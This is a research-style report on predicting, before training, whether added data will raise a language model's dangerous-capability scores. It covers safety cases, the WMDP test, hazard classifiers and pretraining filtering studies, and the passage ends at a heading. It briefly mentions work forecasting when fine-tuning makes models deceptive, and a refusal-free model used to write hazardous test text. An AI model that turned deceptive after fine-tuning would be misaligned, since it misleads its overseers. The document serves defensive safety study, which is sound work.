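# Predicting whether new training data will give an AI model dangerous capabilities

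## What is being forecast, and why before training?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from the text its developer trains it on. Some of those abilities could help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, so developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, usually after training. Forecasting from data does part of this work earlier. The forecaster takes a model and a planned change to its training data, and estimates which test scores would change, and by how much, before anyone has paid for the training.

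The prediction is hard because text is not labeled with the abilities it teaches. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats training data as the main factor a developer can control once the model design and training recipe are fixed, but describes the data's link to capability as indirect. For example, a model can learn to solve tasks from a textbook passage that contains definitions, derivations and worked examples but sets no tasks.

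### Some training vocabulary

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token of a text. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) to make the correct token more probable. Loss measures the prediction error, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A correct token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

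The data mixture is the set of sources in the training data and the share of training tokens each one gets. If scientific papers get 15% of a one-trillion-token run, the model trains on 150 billion tokens of papers, whatever the size of the collection. The run may repeat a small collection several times or sample only part of a large one.

Models and their training datasets are now very large. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, which the company pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens and then trained further in two stages of "midtraining". This term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, the final phase, which prepares a model for its intended use, such as following instructions. Midtraining uses less data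 than pretraining and more than post-training, and it typically mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, falls quickly during this phase.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on a tenth as many tokens (50 billion) with a higher share of instructive and domain-specific data. They call the second stage annealing, another name for midtraining.

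In continued pretraining, a related practice, a developer takes an existing base model, often someone else's, and trains it further on a new mixture with the same next-token objective. Developers can make a data addition during either late-stage training or continued pretraining. A data addition is a planned change that puts new data into the mixture or raises the share of data already there.

### Inability claims

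Adding training data matters for safety partly because of how developers argue that a model is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of argument. A developer may argue that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. The simplest argument is inability: "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on this argument at the time, explicitly or implicitly.

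To support an inability claim using the template, the developer first describes a threat, such as a person without technical training using the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks that stand in for the skills the attack would need, tests the model on them, and argues from its poor scores that it does not pose the threat. Each step needs its own support, including evidence that the proxy tasks resemble the real ones.

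*Safety Cases* (2024) lists the premises of such an argument, including that the system must stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as it learns or as people modify it during the period of use. Further training on new data can make that premise false without anyone intending it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. AI developers keep retraining their models and refreshing the data, so evidence gathered on the old version no longer covers the new one.

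It is already hard to claim that the strongest models lack dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Inability claims remain largely convincing for smaller models and for models whose developers have removed hazardous material from the training data.

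In an invented example, a developer claims that its base model lacks hazardous virology knowledge because it scores low on a virology test. To make the model more useful to biologists, the developer plans to continue pretraining it on 200 billion tokens. Life-science papers and laboratory protocols will make up 20 billion of these, and the rest will be general text and code. Nobody has added weapons instructions to the corpus. The life-science portion is mostly ordinary biology, but some papers discuss viruses in detail. The developer wants to know whether its claim will still hold after this training.

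### The forecast as a formula

A capability evaluation is a test that scores what a model knows or can do, and the thing to forecast is the score change. For evaluation j, with score sⱼ, it is

Δⱼ(a | θ, w, B) = E[sⱼ after training with a] − E[sⱼ after training without a]

Here a is the data addition, θ the starting checkpoint, w the rest of the mixture, and B the remaining training budget in tokens. E is the average over repeated runs, because two runs on the same data in a different order end with slightly different scores. The formula adapts conditional data value from *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

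The terms after the vertical bar are needed because the same documents can have different effects in different training runs. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, and data that contributed nothing early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. If the invented model has already trained on most of the open virology literature, another 20 billion tokens of biology may barely change its virology score. If an earlier developer filtered that literature out, the same tokens could change the score a lot. The budget also matters, because a 10% share of a 20-billion-token run is only two billion tokens of biology.

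"Without a" also needs a definition. In the invented case, the natural comparison is a run of the same length in which general text and code fill all 200 billion tokens. The biology then replaces 20 billion tokens of other material, so the score change includes whatever the model loses by not seeing them. Its coding score might fall, for example. Keeping the original 200 billion tokens and adding the biology at the end would be a different change, with a different answer. Matlin and colleagues stress, for methods that trace behaviour to data, that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another.

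The full output is a list of these changes, one for each evaluation. In the invented case, it would cover virology, chemistry, cyberattack, general biology and ordinary language ability. Averaging the changes would hide the one the developer is worried about. Matlin and colleagues recommend treating the results of a data change as a joint outcome, with each one listed separately, so that a gain on one measure cannot make up for an unacceptable result on another.

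### Size, ranking and threshold

A forecast can take three forms. It can give the size of a score change, such as six points on the virology test. It can rank candidate mixtures, for example by predicting that papers together with protocols would raise the score more than papers alone. Or it can give a yes or no answer, or a probability, for whether a score will cross a threshold fixed in advance.

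A forecast can be right in one form and wrong in another. Suppose the invented model would score 40% on the virology test without the added data, and its developer has promised to withdraw the inability claim at 50%. The forecaster predicts a rise of six points, but the real rise is twelve. The forecast got the direction right and may still have ranked the two mixtures correctly, but it wrongly led the developer to expect a score below 50%, when the model actually scores 52%. A ranking is often enough for choosing between mixtures, but a developer defending an inability claim needs to know whether the score will reach the threshold, which takes a fairly good estimate of the size of the rise.

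Research on fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, offers an example of the first form. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict unintended preferences that a model picks up from harmless-looking text. They ran the candidate data through the model before fine-tuning, averaged the internal activity it produced, and added that average back in while the model answered test questions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the method predicted that the rate of naming the panda as favourite animal would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and after training it was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the method predicted 22.0%, but the rate after training was 98.4%. For New York as favourite place, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The panda result also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because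 Wang and colleagues reported the best result over a range of strengths for the added signal, and a real forecaster would have to fix the strength beforehand.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold form. It poses over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would raise a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, by a statistically significant margin and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The best forecaster scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of yes from no. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and guessed scored between 0.48 and 0.65. These results concern misbehaviour after fine-tuning, not knowledge gained in pretraining, so they don't show how accurate forecasts would be in the invented case.

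They do show how a yes-or-no forecaster can be accurate overall without detecting any harm. Only about 22% of the questions in the test set had the answer yes, so a forecaster who always said no would have been right about 78% of the time but would have flagged none of the datasets that did damage. A miss is a forecast of no material score change for an addition that does cause one. For dangerous capabilities, the rate of misses matters more than overall accuracy.

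### The WMDP test

Most of the available evidence uses one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it from four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores 25%. The published version of their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, counts 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Another version counts 4,157.

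Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from descriptions of how an attacker might proceed. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the writers aimed to test knowledge that leads to such facts, is closely related to them, or forms part of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that specialists judged sensitive. The biology part covers six topics, including dual-use virology (research that serves both medicine and weapons), the history of biological weapons, and methods for rebuilding viruses from genetic sequences.

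Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Their one check on the proxy used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This result supports the test as a measure of knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how much practical help a model would give someone in a laboratory.

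WMDP also leaves capable models little room to raise their scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with three other openly available models, and their biology scores range from 78.1% to 86.4%. New data can barely raise the score of a model that already answers 86% of the questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so its score could still rise or fall a lot. WMDP is therefore most informative for forecasts about small models and filtered ones, which are also the models that developers can still plausibly claim lack dangerous capabilities.

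### Why not simply test afterwards?

A multiple-choice test is quick to run, and a measured score is better than a predicted one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, gives several reasons to wait until after training. Misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only when a model is widely available, so developers can assess that risk close to release. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and closer tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle for an attacker take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A model that improves only a little on its predecessor needs less testing, and a company that can quickly change or restrict a service has some ability to correct a mistake.

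The first problem with testing only after training is the cost of the run. If the hypothetical model fails its virology test after 200 billion tokens, the developer must discard the run, repeat it without part of the corpus, or try to suppress what the model has learned. The developer also can't tell from the failed test which data was responsible. Measuring the score change properly would require the comparison run as well, and few developers would pay for a second full run just for that. Forecasting can take much less computing time. The method of Wang and colleagues took 449 seconds in a case where the actual fine-tuning took 2,519, although the ratio may be different for pretraining.

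Security is another reason to forecast before training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some capabilities would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries, who might steal a model's weights during training. A test at the end of training would come too late to prevent such a theft. With a forecast, the developer could tighten security before the run starts or modify the training data, which the Forum mentions as a pre-emptive step when a team expects high-risk capabilities.

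*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that risks spread irreversibly across borders once a developer publishes a model's weights. That alone is a reason to test the model before release, which a developer can do after training. But the agenda also describes careful curation and filtering of training data as currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. To use that safeguard, a developer has to decide before training which data to leave out, and needs some estimate of how each part of the data would affect the model.

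Testing after training is probably enough when a modest amount of data is added to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The case for forecasting is stronger for more expensive training runs, and strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights. Even then, the forecast supplements testing, and Chen and colleagues likewise present theirs as a complement to auditing the finished model.

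### Four ways to make the forecast

The developer could use four methods to assess the 20 billion tokens of biology. A hazard classifier is a program that scores every document or token for hazardous content, so that the developer can see how much of the corpus looks dangerous. Proxy runs are small training runs with and without the biology, which the developer uses to predict the results of the full-size target run. A data-mixture scaling law is a formula, fitted to many such runs, that predicts loss or a score from the mixture shares, model size and amount of training data. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular documents contributed to an existing model's behaviour, which may indicate what similar documents would do in the next run.

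## What can a hazard classifier say about a planned corpus?

Hazard classifiers are the quickest of the four methods to apply, because they need only the text, not a training run of the model in question. The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every document that scores above it. In the invented case, the flagged documents might contain 40 million of the 20 billion tokens of biology. To use that number as a forecast, the developer has to know how many of the flags are wrong and how much hazardous text the classifier missed. The developer then has to convert flagged tokens into points on the virology test, which is harder.

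Most evidence about these classifiers comes from filtering, in which developers remove flagged text before training. The classifiers can also score a corpus that the developer plans to keep.

### Five designs

The simplest design searches documents for terms on a list. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the topics that the WMDP biology questions cover. They prompted the model again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own, and dropped terms that occurred mostly in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and a document containing two or more of them went on to a second check. The list is broad and includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of harmless text.

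A variant looks for specific names instead of general vocabulary. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a list of names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by how densely those names appeared in it. A one-page note that mentions a listed name ten times therefore scores higher than a book that mentions it ten times.

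Bag-of-words classifiers learn from labelled examples which words are associated with a hazard. FastText, a widely used program of this kind, assigns a list of numbers to each word and each short run of neighbouring words, averages these lists over the document, and converts the average into a probability. Training adjusts the numbers until hazardous examples get high probabilities and harmless ones get low ones. FastText doesn't use word order beyond those short runs, so a safety notice about a pathogen and a protocol for growing it may get similar scores.

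This design works poorly on rare topics. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, includes a test on mathematics pages, which make up less than 0.5% of the web pages involved. With a low threshold, a basic fastText classifier found 98.5% of the pages from hand-checked mathematics sites, but it also kept 47.9% of all pages. At a stricter threshold it kept 3.8% of all pages, but its recall fell to 74.6%. A language model with 32 billion parameters, which labelled every page by subject, found 98.0% of the pages from those sites and kept 0.5% of all pages. Hazardous text is also rare, probably more so than mathematics.

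To build a fine-tuned classifier, a developer trains a small language model on labelled documents to output a single probability of hazard. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents. They split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk's probability of hazard was above 0.0105, or only about 1%. Their expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, while real training data also includes lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web pages that another model had labelled.

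A prompted classifier needs no training. The developer writes a description of what counts as hazardous, and a large general-purpose model compares each document with it. The developer can change the target by editing the description, so this design is the most adaptable, but it also takes the most compute to run.

The holdout-loss method compares two language models, one ordinary and one specialised in hazardous text. Each document d gets the score

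H(d) = L_ordinary(d) − L_specialised(d)

where L is the model's average loss per token. Suppose a hazardous document has a loss of 2.8 under the ordinary model and 2.2 under the specialised one. Its score is 0.6, because the specialised model has trained on similar material and predicts it better. A football report might have a loss of 2.8 under both, which gives a score of zero. The subtraction is necessary because some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy for any model to predict, and a low loss under the specialised model alone would wrongly mark it as hazardous. Chen and colleagues made the specialised model in two ways, by fine-tuning on hazardous documents and by placing such documents in the prompt as examples.

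All of these designs can score whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) works with individual tokens instead.

### The cost of scoring trillions of tokens

Keyword search and fastText run on ordinary processors. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fastText needs 1,000 hours on one machine with 80 processors to score 15 trillion tokens. A classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 GPU-hours for the same job (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips used to train AI models). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports scoring 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours, which is a similar rate.

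The classifier behind *Essential-Web v1.0* is also small, with half a billion parameters, but it writes out labels in twelve categories for each document. It processed 70 documents per second on each GPU and took about 90,000 GPU-hours to label the full collection. The prompted 32-billion-parameter model that supplied its training labels processed 1.4 documents per second on each GPU and would have needed about 4.7 million GPU-hours.

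| Classifier | Cost per trillion tokens | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 67 hours on one 80-processor machine | Wang and colleagues |
| Classifier built on a language model | 400 GPU-hours | Wang and colleagues |
| Small fine-tuned model, one score per document | 500 GPU-hours | Minder and colleagues |
| Small fine-tuned model, twelve written labels | 3,750 GPU-hours | *Essential-Web v1.0* |
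| Prompted model with 32 billion parameters | 195,000 GPU-hours | *Essential-Web v1.0* |

These studies used different chips, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. O'Brien and colleagues used about 28,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Scoring a trillion tokens with the prompted model would take nearly seven times as many GPU-hours as training one of those models on the same tokens.

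Holdout loss also takes a lot of compute. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) points out that methods of this type have to train a reference model, which takes far more compute than running one, and then run both models over all the data. Putting hazardous examples in the prompt avoids the training, but every document still goes through two models.

Developers reduce the computation needed by filtering in stages. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list to clear 91.58% of pretraining documents, so only the remainder needed the fine-tuned classifier. They estimate that the whole pipeline, including the preparation of labelled examples, used 0.83% as much computation as training. That figure counts arithmetic on GPUs and excludes the keyword search. Filtering took a larger share of GPU time, occupying 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or nearly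 a fifth of the GPU-hours of a training run.

A forecaster needs to score only the added data, which is less text than a developer who filters everything has to score. At the rates in the table, scoring the 20 billion tokens of biology would take about 10 GPU-hours with a small fine-tuned classifier and 3,900 with the prompted model. A company about to train on 200 billion tokens could probably afford either.

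### Rare hazards and false flags

A classifier's recall is the share of hazardous documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, depends on the corpus as well as the classifier.

If a corpus of 10 million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 of them and misses 50. It also flags about 100,000 harmless documents, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is hazardous.

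Researchers often summarise a classifier with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. On the corpus of 10 million documents, its precision is 0.9% and its F1 is about 0.02. A high F1 on a balanced test therefore does not guarantee that the number of documents flagged in a real corpus is close to the number that are hazardous.

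The number of flags also changes very little with the number of hazardous documents, which is what the developer cares about. If the corpus contained 2,000 hazardous documents instead of 1,000, the number of flags would rise from about 100,900 to 101,900, less than 1%. A change in the harmless text could easily hide that increase. For instance, adding a few thousand chemical safety data sheets might produce more new flags than doubling the hazardous material.

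In principle the developer can correct for false flags. If f is the share of documents flagged, r the recall and b the false-positive rate, the true share of hazardous documents is

p = (f − b) / (r − b)

With the exact values, this gives the right answer of one in 10,000. But the developer has to know b, the false-positive rate, very precisely. If they thought it was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would calculate that the corpus held about 11,600 hazardous documents, when it actually holds 1,000.

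Minder and colleagues found errors of this kind in practice. Their classifier scored documents for general harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and put 1.0% of them in the top class. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 of those top-class documents. It rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false flags were domain-registration records, spam, safety data sheets and source code. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier had scored 3 or 4, the stronger model rated only three as severe. But those two classes together hold nearly four times as many documents as the top class, so if that rate is typical, they contain more than a quarter of the severe documents among those scored 3 to 5.

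Checking a sample of the documents a classifier flagged is therefore useful and takes little work. Finding the hazardous documents it failed to flag is much harder. In the example, the 50 unflagged hazardous documents are among 9.9 million harmless ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged documents at random would most likely find none. Minder and colleagues audited only flagged documents, so they have no estimate of how many harmful documents their classifier scored below the threshold.

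O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list had a recall of 98%, but that figure also doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages the list misses. The web pages in their test were ones the list had already caught, so a hazardous page with fewer than two listed terms could not have been included. The 98% describes only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list's precision was 58% on that material and 44% with the web pages included, in a test set where over a third of the documents were hazardous.

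How much 50 unflagged documents matter depends on how quickly a model learns from them. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. In its largest experiment, a model of about one billion parameters, first trained without the medical text, matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after training on 100,000 tokens of them. The 50 unflagged documents would contain half that many tokens if each had 1,000, which is about the average for web documents. This comparison overstates the danger, because the DETER model received its medical text all together, while the 50 documents would be scattered through 10 billion tokens of other material. Matching the loss on medical papers is also easier than learning the facts in them. Still, a developer can't assume that a few unflagged documents are harmless.

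Given the base rates, an obvious way to reduce false flags is to run the 100,000 flagged documents through a better classifier that uses more compute. A prompted 32-billion-parameter model could process them in about 20 GPU-hours. Anthropic tried a similar filter and trained models on the filtered data.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues tried six classification methods for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The methods used named-entity matching, fastText, fine-tuned and prompted language models, and holdout loss. The fine-tuned classifier used a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's small commercial models. The prompted classifiers and the holdout-loss method used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

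They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For hazardous documents, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions. The harmless ones were answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. On this set, the best prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Named-entity matching had no F1 score because its list covered only some of the hazards.

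Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole pretraining corpus, so the team scored everything with the fine-tuned classifier and compared three filters. The first used the fine-tuned classifier alone. The second also flagged documents with a high density of listed names. The third was a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier to the fine-tuned one.

To measure each filter's effect, they pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. This comparison is close to the one in the score-change formula, with the sign reversed.

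Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Chance is 25%, so above-chance accuracy fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics did not fall significantly at that threshold, though the mathematics results were noisier across the range of thresholds. The filter removed some text that contributed to the hazardous score, but the study doesn't establish how much of the remaining two thirds came from hazardous documents the classifier missed and how much from ordinary science.

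Adding the named-entity list did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse, even though that classifier had the highest F1. The two-step filter raised hazardous accuracy slightly above the level without filtering.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic test documents, which were all answers to exam questions, written by versions of the same model. A classifier can do well on that test by telling weapons-related questions from ordinary biology questions, yet still misjudge a conference paper, a forum thread or a badly scanned manual. They add that hazard may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets the classifier learn from labelled cases.

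Some of the rise may be noise, since it was slight and even the reported accuracies are uncertain by 0.4 points. The replacement documents could also have taught the model some of the tested material. Neither possibility makes the F1 scores more useful. The classifier with the higher score (0.96 versus 0.94) was the wrong choice, and the team discovered this only by pretraining models, which a forecast is supposed to make unnecessary. The team also read samples of flagged documents, which matched the material they meant to remove. This check can reveal documents flagged by mistake, but not hazardous text left in the corpus.

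### From flagged tokens to a score change

A count of flagged tokens is most useful for comparing similar corpora and for choosing which documents an expert should read first. If one batch of virology papers has ten times as many flagged tokens as another from the same journals, it probably contains more of the material that WMDP tests, since the false-positive rate should be about the same for both. A very low count from a classifier with high recall on the relevant kind of text is some evidence that the corpus contains little openly hazardous material. Such a count better supports a forecast that the score will change little than a forecast of any particular number.

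To forecast the test score, the developer would need a conversion rate from flagged tokens to points on the test. Chen and colleagues report how far the score fell, but not how many tokens their filter removed. The amount flagged also depends on how the filter is set up. On one late-stage corpus, O'Brien and colleagues flagged 9.36% of documents with the keyword list alone, and 4.96% when the fine-tuned classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged.

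Experiments with image generators suggest that unsafe output does not rise at a constant rate with the amount of flagged training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on image collections that differed in how many images a classifier had flagged as unsafe. They then measured how often the model produced unsafe images, mostly in response to prompts designed to elicit them. The rate was 16.6% with no flagged images and 20.6% with 1.2% flagged. Going from 5% to 9.6% flagged raised it by less than one point, from 25.5% to 26.4%. The size of the collection also mattered, as the same 96,000 flagged images led to a rate of 20.6% in a collection of 7.9 million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. Different types of flagged image also had different effects. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged images in the original collection but accounted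 for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that flagged data added. These numbers don't carry over to text, because producing an unsafe picture is different from knowing virology. They do show that equal counts of flagged items can have unequal effects even when the model and training recipe are fixed.

A count also leaves out what the model already knows, which the score-change formula includes through the starting checkpoint θ. The classifier flags the same 40 million tokens whatever the base model has trained on. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for training-data attribution, tests data-selection methods on both an early and a late checkpoint because the most useful data changes as training goes on. Holdout loss comes closest of the five classifier designs to including prior knowledge. If the ordinary model in the comparison were the developer's own checkpoint, hazardous text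 that it already predicted well would get a low score. Chen and colleagues used the method only to recognise hazardous text, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles.

The classifier's scores also don't account for repetition unless the developer adds it. The corpus that Minder and colleagues used repeats documents between two and seven times to give more weight to good text. The classifier scored each document once per file and copied the score to the duplicates. A developer who counts unique documents will understate how much flagged text the model trains on. Multiplying by the number of repeats gives the right number of tokens, but using that number to estimate what the model learns assumes that it learns as much from the fifth pass over a paper as from the first. In the image experiments, doubling the training time while keeping the flagged share at 0.6% only raised the unsafe rate from 18.4%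 to 18.8%. The effect may be different for factual knowledge learned from text.

The largest gap is that dangerous capabilities can transfer from text that no classifier flags. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that moderation classifiers judge what a text means, not how much it influences the model, and that they work only within categories fixed in advance. They propose an attribution method instead, but Jiao and colleagues found that simple classifiers sometimes match or beat such methods at finding unsafe data. The objection about categories is still hard to dismiss. Reflection AI, for example, filtered the training data of its Beam model for personal information and sexual content, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work. The number of texts flagged by filters like these would give no information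 about virology.

Even a classifier built for the right hazard has trouble with text whose danger depends on how it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether data is harmful depends on context, that filtering is harder when text is in many languages, and that training on virology papers might make a model better at harmful biology tasks. In the image experiments, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, but 13.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. They attribute much of this to the model's ability to combine harmless elements. Similarly, lessons on cell culture, genetics and immunology in the 20 billion tokens of biology would get few flags but could still raise the virology score of a model that lacked the basics.

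## Does removing flagged data move the scores it was expected to move?

Filtering experiments are the best available way to check whether flagged text is responsible for a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge. If it is, a model trained without that text should score lower on the test than one trained on the full corpus, and about the same on unrelated tests. In Anthropic's study, filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP. Filtering had a larger effect in a more detailed experiment on biology, and apparently a smaller one when a Chinese company tried it on hacking.

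### Biology models with and without the flagged text

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains and publishes language models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each one from scratch with the same settings, so any difference in scores should come from the data or from chance.

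The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web pages. Web pages also made up half of the 50 billion late-stage tokens, and the rest was mainly academic papers (23%), question-and-answer and other instruction data (20%) and Wikipedia (7%). The team used more scientific text than was in the mixture they modelled theirs on, because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP so that the filters would have something to remove. Filtering would probably have a smaller effect on a more typical mixture.

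The strong filter used the keyword list alone in both stages, and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the late stage it removed a document only if the fine-tuned classifier also flagged it, which nearly halved the number removed.

All the runs had to be equally long, so the filtered models were trained on some of their remaining documents twice. With the weak filter, the team also filled the gap in the late-stage data with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

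| Test (accuracy, %) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
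| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

The hard-to-guess set leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the version with hidden options, the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the answers together.

On the full test, the strong filter removed 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy and the weak filter 42%. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance, so filtering seemed to remove nearly all of it. The measured loss of hazardous knowledge therefore depends on the question format, and a forecast of the WMDP score has to specify which format it means.

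The filters might have lowered the scores by removing exam-style text instead of biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the hard-to-guess questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The gains also suggest that adding practice questions to the training data can slightly raise a hazardous-knowledge score even when the text contains no flagged biology.

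Scores on unrelated tests mostly stayed within a point of the unfiltered model's. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, while the weak filter left it almost unchanged. The size of the rise on LAMBADA, which nobody predicted, is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the unfiltered model. The rise is seven points from one score and about two points from the other, 51.9%.

The team tested ordinary biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They describe the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor, but their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology. A developer who wants a model useful to biologists would need to look more closely at how filtering affects ordinary biology.

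### Removing twice as much made little difference

The strong filter removed about 8.3 million late-stage documents and the weak filter about 4.4 million. Removing the additional 3.9 million had no clear effect on hazardous knowledge. The strong-filter model scored 1.3 points lower than the weak-filter model on the full test and 2.3 points lower with the options hidden, but 1.4 points higher on the hard-to-guess questions. A score on 868 questions has a random error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs, and the team released only one model for each combination of filters.

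They also used the classifier in pretraining. All four combinations averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% across the hard-to-guess and hidden-option tests, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model.

The likely explanation is that most of the extra documents were harmless, since the classifier had cleared them. Someone who predicted the score change from the number of flagged documents would have wrongly expected the strong filter to have a noticeably larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because the two filters also differed in what replaced the removed text, and the additional science in the weak-filter run may have raised some of its scores.

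O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the mild side effects that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be true of general abilities, but the similar WMDP scores suggest that removing less could work as well. They trained a model that would help to settle this, using a filter that removed only documents to which the classifier gave a hazard probability above 0.5, instead of 0.0105. It removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of late-stage ones. Their comparison of the filters leaves out this model's scores, but they have published the model, so anyone can test it. If it scored as low as the other filtered models, about a ninth of the pretraining documents removed by the strong filter would account for most of the effect.

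### Putting hazard-related papers back

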